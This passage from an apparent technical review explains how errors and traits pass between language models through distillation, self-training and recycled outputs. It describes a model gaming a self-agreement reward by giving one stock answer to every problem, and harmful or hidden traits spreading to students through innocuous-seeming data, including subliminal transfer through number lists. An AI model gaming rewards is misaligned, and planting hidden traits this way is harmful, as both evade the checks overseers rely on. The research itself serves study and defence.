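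Each student trained on its own outputs for 42 steps of 128 prompts, with either forward or reverse KL. The last two columns show how far its error rate rose, in percentage points:

| Student (billions of parameters) | Teacher's error rate | Rise under forward KL | Rise under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8) | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
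| Qwen3.5 (2) | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 (7) | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

The students had hardly ever made the error before distillation, so nearly all of the rise under forward KL was inherited. The result was similar when the teacher repeated an item's ID or put a wrong number in a database query. Even when a teacher closed the list early in 78 percent of samples, students trained with reverse KL did not pick up the error within 42 steps.

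Reverse KL was nevertheless training the students. On the tokens that stated the items' scores, it brought the Qwen3 student closer to its teacher than forward KL did. Larger training steps did not explain the contrast either. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the weights slightly more than forward KL but raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9. (In three further runs the rise was 0.9 points.)

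Forward KL did not pass on every teacher error. One teacher replaced the seventh item's ID with an invented ten-token string in 18.5 percent of samples. Students trained with forward KL deviated from the real IDs in 12.3 percent of samples, but never wrote the teacher's string. A student can learn the rest of the string from the teacher only after writing its beginning, which the students had rarely done.

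### Changing the size of the gradient

Li and colleagues tested the explanation directly by altering the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update. Decisions about whether to close the list after the seventh item made up 0.6 percent of positions in the Qwen3 student's text. These positions accounted for about 0.1 percent of the total gradient under reverse KL and 5 to 14 percent under forward KL.

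The researchers kept the direction of the reverse KL gradient everywhere, but at these decisions they scaled it up to the size of the forward KL gradient. The Qwen3 students then closed the list early in 20 percent of samples and the Llama students in 24 percent, up from almost none. Just tripling the gradient at these decisions raised the Qwen3 rate by 7 percentage points.

The opposite change, shrinking forward KL's gradient at the same decisions to the size of reverse KL's, stopped the error from passing to the Llama students but only halved the transfer to the Qwen3 students. A small gradient at the decision is therefore enough to explain why reverse KL failed to pass on the error, but forward KL can also pass it on through training at other positions.

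Adding a little forward KL removes much of the protection. A loss that was 95 percent reverse KL and 5 percent forward KL raised the Qwen3 students' error rate by 9.6 points. Developers may have other reasons to combine the two. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that reverse KL makes a student's output less varied, so they add forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. A teacher that makes an error one time in five is somewhat uncertain at that point, so their method might let the error through, although Li's team did not test it.

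The formula for reverse KL predicts the speed of transfer poorly. For the original Qwen3 student, it predicts a rise of 1.7 points after 42 steps, and 9.3 points at ten times the learning rate, both well above the observed values. Yet it also predicts that no run will reach an error rate of 10 percent within 210 steps, but three of eight did.

One reason is that the formula treats each position in a text as if it had its own adjustable scores, but in a real network all positions share the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) analyses how an update at one position therefore changes predictions at others, including in texts outside the training data. Li's measurements fit this. Under reverse KL, the size of the change at a decision had almost no relation to the student's starting probability there.

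### When reverse KL passes an error on

The three Qwen3 runs that acquired the error during longer training ended with error rates of 17 to 20 percent, close to their teacher's rate. The other five never made more than one error in 800 samples at any check. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs acquired the error and kept it. A run that hasn't acquired the error after 42 steps may therefore still acquire it by step 210.

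Reverse KL also spreads an error quickly if the student already makes it, even very rarely. Li and colleagues prepared students with different starting rates and trained each for 42 steps:

| Student | Starting error rate | Rise under reverse KL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 0.11% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 0.09% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 0.33% | 14.7 |

The threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.11 percent for the Qwen3 student and between 0.09 and 0.33 percent for the Qwen3.5 student. Errors this rare are easy to overlook, because an engineer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000.

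A student can also pick up a rare error from its teacher while the teacher is correcting a common one. The researchers built a Qwen3 student that often continued past the end of the list but never closed it early. When a teacher that sometimes closed the list early corrected the overruns, the student's rate of closing early rose by 9 points. A teacher without this error corrected the overruns just as thoroughly, and the rate rose by less than 0.1 points. The correction probably made closing more likely in general, which raised the probability of closing early out of the range where reverse KL has little effect.

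Some training recipes push the student beyond its teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and the student's starting version. This amplifies errors that have begun to spread. One Qwen3 student's error rate rose from 1.3 percent to about 49 percent, although its teacher's rate was 19.4 percent.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, reverse KL also passed on ordinary phrases that the student had not used before. Li's team found 1,248 phrases typical of the teacher but absent from 1,024 of the student's starting samples. After training, the student had closed 97 percent of the gap to the teacher's rate for the median phrase. Most of these phrases combined words the student already used, so it may have given each word a much higher probability than it gave the injected error. The experiment also had fewer steps but used a higher learning rate and larger batches, which made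 its training budget about 57 times larger.

### Errors that greedy decoding hides

Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, in which it always writes the most probable token. A student that closes the list early 20 percent of the time still assigns a higher probability to continuing, so its greedy output is a complete list. The Qwen3 students trained with forward KL produced valid lists 99.7 percent of the time under greedy decoding but made the error in about 13 percent of random samples. Greedy tests are therefore unreliable, although they did reveal some damage in the Llama and Olmo students.

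An audit should therefore draw random samples, preferably with the settings the deployed model will use. Li and colleagues drew four samples for each of about 200 prompts not in the training data. They also recommend measuring, before distillation, how often the student makes each known teacher error, since that rate helps predict whether reverse KL will spread the error.

The scoring rule also affects which saved model is selected. In 13 groups of saved models, each containing a healthy and a failing version, choosing the model with the best average quality among readable outputs selected a failing one in eight groups. Counting unreadable outputs as zero avoided this in all 13.

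### Missing facts, new skills and inherited habits

The property that delays the transfer of rare errors from teacher to student also delays the transfer of useful knowledge. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, represented facts as random tables that a model could only memorise, and skills as ways of combining table entries. When a teacher had memorised five tables that its student had not, training with reverse KL raised the student's accuracy on them to only 13 percent on average across four models. For Qwen3-4B, switching to forward KL raised accuracy from 11 to 54 percent.

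Reverse KL did teach students to solve problems with a branching structure. They solved 79 percent of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with under 1 percent for controls whose teacher lacked the skill. This seems to conflict with Li's results, since the students had almost never solved such problems before. But each problem had seven steps, and a student that gets each step right half the time solves fewer than 1 percent of problems. The students may therefore have already made the right choice at individual steps often enough for reverse KL to strengthen those choices.

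Piskorz and colleagues found a similar pattern with language when they trained English-speaking students to match a teacher that had been told to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own texts mostly kept to English, but those trained with forward KL or on the teacher's texts switched almost entirely to Spanish. The researchers suggest that students kept to English because the teacher still gave English a high probability after an English beginning. That can't be the whole explanation, because students trained with forward KL switched to Spanish even when they trained on their own texts.

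Choosing reverse KL to keep out rare errors can lower accuracy. Across three reasoning tasks, Piskorz's student models scored 71 to 73 percent with forward KL in every setting, but between 35 and 72 percent with reverse KL. Training on the student's own texts did not consistently help on these tasks, though it did on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. The teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which left little room for errors to compound.

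The student's own texts can also put the teacher in unfamiliar situations, as happened to the driving teacher that could only advise braking. Hong and colleagues describe students whose texts degenerated until the teacher could no longer help them recover. Training the students on the teacher's texts first helped prevent this. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that if the two models' predictions overlap little at the start, reusing texts from the untrained student works better than collecting new ones.

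Other studies show that reverse KL can pass on a teacher's broad habits. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) finds that students in on-policy distillation pick up formatting conventions and stock patterns of reasoning that have little to do with the question. Its remedy is to compare the teacher's scores with and without the prompt and discard influential scores that barely change.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reverse KL is not a general safeguard. The researchers trained Llama teachers to give harmful answers on narrow subjects, then distilled them into students using harmless prompts. On test questions, the teachers gave harmful answers 83 percent of the time. Students trained on their own texts with reverse KL did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for students that imitated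 the teachers' filtered texts.

The original Llama model already gave harmful answers to 6.7 percent of these questions, far above the starting rates at which reverse KL spread Li's list error. But existing errors cannot be the whole cause, because when Askin's team removed a Qwen3 student's harmful answers before each update, the trait still spread just as far. It must have spread through tokens in harmless answers, much as the early closing spread with the correction of overlong lists.

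## Training on a model's own outputs

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own text, but a separate teacher scores that text. Developers can also do without the separate teacher and let a model learn from its own earlier outputs. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model generates several outputs for each task.
2. A filter keeps some of them. The filter may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, another model's judgement or a vote among the outputs.
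3. Developers train the model on the outputs that pass.
4. They repeat the loop with the updated model.

Here the teacher is the previous version of the model itself. If the filter kept every output, a student that fitted the data perfectly would be identical to its teacher. Almost everything the student learns therefore comes from the filter, which also determines which errors it inherits.

### How a filter selects errors

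Let p be the share of outputs of one kind, and k the fraction of these that the filter keeps. A student that reproduces the filtered data exactly will produce this kind of output with probability

p′ = p · k / (average of k over all outputs)

Suppose a model answers physics problems. Of its answers, 60 percent are right, 30 percent contain an arithmetic error and 10 percent use the wrong units. A checker repeats the arithmetic. It passes every right answer and catches 80 percent of the arithmetic errors, but it doesn't check units.

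| | Right | Arithmetic slips | Wrong units | Wrong units as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| After round 1 | 78.9% | 7.9% | 13.2% | 62.5% |
| After round 2 | 84.3% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 89% |
| After round 3 | 85.4% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 98% |

Accuracy rises in every round, and so does the frequency of wrong units, because discarding the slips increases the share of both correct answers and answers with wrong units. Further rounds cannot raise accuracy above 85.7 percent.

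A filter can also be more likely to keep errors than correct answers, as the old braking controller would be if it rejected every drive that stopped for a parked truck. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, so using a language model as the filter carries a similar risk.

### Majority votes

Without an answer key, developers often take the model's most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the correct one:

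| Answers in the vote | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate bad luck in sampling from a model that favours the wrong answer. If the model is right with probability ρ, the chance that m votes miss its favoured answer is at most

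e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This falls quickly as m grows. But more votes never change which answer the model favours.

Training then makes the model usually give the answer that won the vote. If the model favours the correct answer on 700 of 1,000 such questions, it gets 0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 300 = 540 right on average before training, and nearly 700 after training on large votes. On the other 300, it goes from being right 40 percent of the time to being almost always wrong.

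Those 300 errors have also become harder to notice. When asked such a question twice, the original model would have given two different answers 48 percent of the time, a useful sign that it was unsure. The trained model gives the same wrong answer each time. If the 300 questions have something recognisable in common, self-training has made the model consistently wrong in an area where it used to be uncertain.

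### Pseudo-labels and self-taught reasoning

Image researchers ran into this problem before language models made self-training popular. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, using each network's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled pictures. With a plain version of this method, the network overfitted to its wrong predictions, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced it by blending pairs of pictures and their labels, and by including a minimum number of pictures from the labelled set in each training batch.

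Training a model on the consensus of its own answers cannot help much if the answers are all alike. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a small model that extracts product details from pictures and text. The model generated seven chains of reasoning per item and was trained on their consensus, and its accuracy fell. According to the paper, this probably happened because a small model generates nearly identical chains, so the training reinforces early mistakes.

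Errors can pass even when the filter uses ground truth, because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, trained the original model on it and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the resulting model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for GPT-J trained to answer directly and 73.0 percent for a trained model 30 times larger.

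The filter checked only the final answers, so it kept reasoning that reached a correct answer by luck. A model that knows the answers to half of 1,000 five-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 600 right, 100 of them by guessing. One sixth of the reasoning in the training data then supports a guess. Lucky guesses are much rarer on problems with open numerical answers.

Questions that the model fails contribute nothing to this training, so progress stops when it can't answer any of the remaining ones. Zelikman's team gave the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This sped up learning on addition problems. The final model got 89.5 percent of them right, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained without written reasoning. But the model with the hint is a teacher with information its student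 lacks, so it can write reasoning that justifies the answer but would not have led to it without the hint.

### Rewards from the model's own agreement

Reinforcement learning can repeat the vote at every training step. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise, so training needed no answer key.

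On two of three problem collections, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself worked about as well as training it with the true answers, and roughly doubled its accuracy on separate tests. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, the model reached three quarters of the final score of training with true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed.

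He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards mainly strengthen a model's existing preferences. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model. If a training round ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real training steps raise the odds by less. With enough votes to keep the majority stable, the model ends up always giving its initial favourite, whether or not that answer is right.

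Researchers trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer.

With thousands of problems, all five of the self-generated rewards they tested first raised accuracy and then lowered it. The failures took different forms:

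- Rewarding the total probability of an answer favoured short ones, because every additional token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and a measure of "self-certainty" declined more slowly.

Tuning delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures in long training runs. Of the models tested, only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable with majority voting, and it still collapsed when the reward was self-certainty.

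### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Despite these failures, voting can work as well as true labels early in training, even though many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that this happens because training combines many problems into one update. On their Qwen models, with 64 or more problems per update, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to that problem, and the other problems produced the rest.

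A wrong vote matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes. Errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number. Going from 100 problems to 10,000 multiplies the signal by 100 and the sum of the errors by only 10.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random, and they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with that of an update from uncorrupted rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative value means an update that undoes learning. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

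| Approximate share of rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5 percent of answers, but its update scored 0.997. Those errors were about as scattered as the errors of a random reward. The difference between random and systematic label errors applies here too, but across problems.

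Training a model on its own majority answers can correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training data. Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave the wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 difficult problems. After 20 training steps, it gave the correct majority answer on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Still, training on true answers improved the model more than training on voted answers. The chance that a single answer was right rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with voted ones, or 90 percent as much. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by 9.9 points with true answers and only 2.6 with voted ones. Training on voted answers helped mostly by making the model more often give the answer it already gave most often.

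These runs were too short to reach the collapse that He's and Shafayat's teams saw. Wilson's team examined nine steps closely and found that the errors of successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This effect is most extreme in the final stage of a collapse, when the model gives one stock answer to every problem and its errors all point the same way.

### Limiting the damage

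The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small validation set with true answers is enough to identify when performance peaks. Training on few problems also helps. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, the model did not collapse, but with 512 or more it did. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became nearly unanimous in its wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition sets improved. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, which would leave its general reasoning intact.

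Other methods treat some votes as less reliable. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates on problems where the vote is divided, and their method equalled or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. This reduces errors due to chance in sampling, but it cannot identify a wrong answer that the model consistently gives, because that vote looks as reliable as one for a correct answer.

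An outside check can identify a wrong majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and its method gives more weight to votes that pass a check with external tools. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to this survey, such refinements reduce confirmation bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

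He and colleagues favour checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, which do not become less reliable as the model improves. They also tried letting a model check its own work in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. At around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited weaknesses in its own checking, but they recovered, and the model kept improving. An instruction-trained version's score rose from just over 60 percent to over 80 percent. However, even an exact check can miss errors. If a program's tests leave out one kind of input, errors on that input will survive, as the wrong units did in the physics example.

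### Model collapse

Models trained repeatedly on model outputs can lose information about the original data, even without a bad filter. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later produce a narrow range of outputs that hardly resembles that data.

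The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Draw M numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw M numbers from the new curve, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit measures the variance around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the numbers than the true mean does. On average, it therefore gives a slightly smaller variance than the curve that produced them:

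expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) · old variance

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)^t times the original. With M = 100, 99 percent of the variance is left after one round and about 37 percent after 100 rounds.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov's team proves that the curve still collapses, as does *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024). Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, for example, one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

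Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the data set size M, so large data sets delay collapse considerably. They also calculate how long a word survives if each model learns only word frequencies from the previous model's text, in which case a lost word can never return. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs 20 times has a 97 percent chance.

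In a chain of models, each student learns its teacher's random errors as if they were correct, so a random error in one round becomes a systematic error in all later rounds. When a single student learns from many answers, by contrast, random errors average out.

Shumailov's team tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated this for several generations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when they kept 10 percent of the original text in every round. Later models wrote more text that was very likely under the original model, but also some that the original would never have written.

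Part of this narrowing may have come from generating the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to omit rare ones from the start.

### Keeping the original data

In the main version of that experiment, each model's output replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that people do not normally delete old text when they add new text to the internet. They compared two methods, one that replaced the data each time and one that added each new batch to all the earlier data, including the original.

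For linear regression, they could calculate the difference exactly. Let c be the error of the model trained on the original data. After n rounds, the expected errors are

replacing: c · n

accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When new data are added to old data, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these contributions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 1.63 times the original, compared with 100 times when new data replace old.

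Experiments with real networks mostly agreed. Gerstgrasser's team trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data came from other models. Each generation got worse when the models' outputs replaced the earlier stories, but the error stayed level or fell when the outputs were added to them. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this difference, because models still got worse when trained on equally large collections of only the previous model's stories. Accumulating data also kept the error roughly constant in a model that generates the shapes of molecules, but in a model that generates faces, the error still grew slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

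*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the error is bounded, a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on the real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the contrast between replacing and accumulating data for linear regression. It proves that replacing the data makes the error grow without limit in almost every run, and that accumulating it almost always prevents this.

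More recent work adds fresh real data in each round, as happens when developers collect new text from the internet. The results depend on how much data is fresh and what happens to the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies generators of the type used for images, trained on fresh data and the latest model's output. When only 10 percent of the data was fresh, errors accumulated and the outputs moved further and further from the original data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation error alone is enough to cause drift in such models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

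Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, for Gaussian fits, any fixed share of fresh real data eventually leads back to the true curve, even if nobody can tell which data are real. But their proof assumes that all the old data are kept, and the recovery may be very slow. If at least half of each batch is real, the estimated mean improves about as fast as with real data alone. If nine tenths are synthetic, their model implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. Detecting synthetic text is therefore still worthwhile.

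*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection of samples speeds up collapse. A reward that scores one kind of output slightly higher than others biases the selection in every round.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and the company examined its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

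At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI also looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets. Even a small preference can have a large effect when training repeats it. If outputs with a certain word are 10 percent more likely to survive each round than those without it, their odds grow almost sevenfold in 20 rounds.

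The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the first setting to the second. It also proposes a loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

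OpenAI measured the rise in creature words, the reward's preference for them, their parallel increase in both settings and their presence in the later training data. It did not report how much each step contributed. Measuring that would require control models, such as one trained without the Nerdy reward and another trained with the reward but without the recycled examples. The explanation is convincing as a whole, but the importance of the recycled examples is still an inference.

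OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. The recycled examples, the reward or both could explain this higher use.

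OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5 for Codex that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

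Mentions of goblins were fairly easy to trace because anyone can search for the word. A preference for a certain kind of wrong argument would be much harder to find, and a word filter cannot remove a trait that leaves no visible sign in the generated data.

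## Traits passed on through shared starting weights

A student model can pick up a trait from text its teacher generated, even when neither people nor filters can find any sign of the trait in that text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The effect is by far the strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same pretrained model, so what a student inherits depends partly on its starting weights.

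### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
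4. Researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with 100,000 lists in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. When asked which animal it loves, their Qwen model named a cat in 8 percent of its answers before training and 42 percent afterwards. Nief's team, using an earlier Qwen model with its default system prompt, raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. Cloud's team also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers. But the preference did not transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

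Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues used harmless text to train students of harmful Llama teachers, and the students and teachers had the same starting model. The trait spread more when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a text filter does not inspect, than when they learned from its sampled words.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that abilities and conditional habits can also transfer. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 percent. Training only the attention layers of both models raised the student's score to 59.8 percent. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's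 name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A blind spot also appears only under certain conditions, so this result suggests that a student could inherit one from data that contain no example of it.

### Why copying any output pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud's team proved that if a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, does not move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the objective the teacher was trained on.

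Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss that the teacher's training reduces. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step, which changes its weights by

d = −ε∇L(θ₀)

On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to match the new outputs with squared loss. Its own step is

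s = ηJᵀJd

The matrix J appears twice because the student's weights affect its outputs exactly as the teacher's did at the start. The step changes the student's loss on the teacher's objective by about

∇L · s = −(η/ε)‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so this loss falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if training didn't change the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the first also controls its preference for owls. On one prompt, its output is the first weight plus three times the second. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 0.2, so its output rises by 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one step toward this output, with a learning rate of 0.1, adds 0.02 to its first weight and 0.06 to its second. Its output now matches the teacher's (0.02 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.2), and its preference for owls has risen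 by a tenth as much as the teacher's. If the student must also match the teacher on prompts that combine the weights differently, its first weight has to rise by the full 0.2.

The proof assumes that the teacher and student have identical architectures and starting weights, and that steps are small enough for outputs to change in proportion to the change in weights. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the starting weights differ, the student's J differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and the step can help or harm.

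Real training takes thousands of steps, during which the student's J changes. Kitkana and Arora (2026, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*) tested whether the argument still holds in this case. Their networks had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. In similar tests, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*) found that the skill transferred only when the student shared the teacher's starting weights.

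Kitkana and Arora found that the student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78 percent of steps. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they removed this small component from every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. When they instead weakened it early in training, by penalizing the student for departing from the starting model, accuracy was 49 percent.

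The argument also applies to the braking example. Suppose engineers train a second network on the first network's commands, but delete every scene with a stopped vehicle so that the second network doesn't inherit the blind spot. If both networks start from the same weights, copying the commands in the remaining scenes still makes the second network more like the first, and may lead it to ignore parked trucks too. Starting the second network from different weights would be a sensible precaution in addition to the deletion.

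### The steering-vector account

The theorem doesn't explain what changes inside a language model, and researchers disagreed about this in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a single steering vector. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it talk about cats.

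Blank and colleagues computed the average change that the cat instruction made to the teacher's activations and the average change that training made to the student's. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, even with the instruction still in place. Adding that vector to a model without the instruction made the model write numbers that transferred the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

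This account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally came to prefer those whose vectors most readily made the untrained model name them (a correlation of 0.75). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no such effect did not transfer. According to Blank and colleagues, traits don't pass between different base models because a vector's side effects on numbers are specific to one model. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) add in *Subliminal Steering* that applying a vector to certain layers of the teacher shifts the student's activations in the same direction at those layers.

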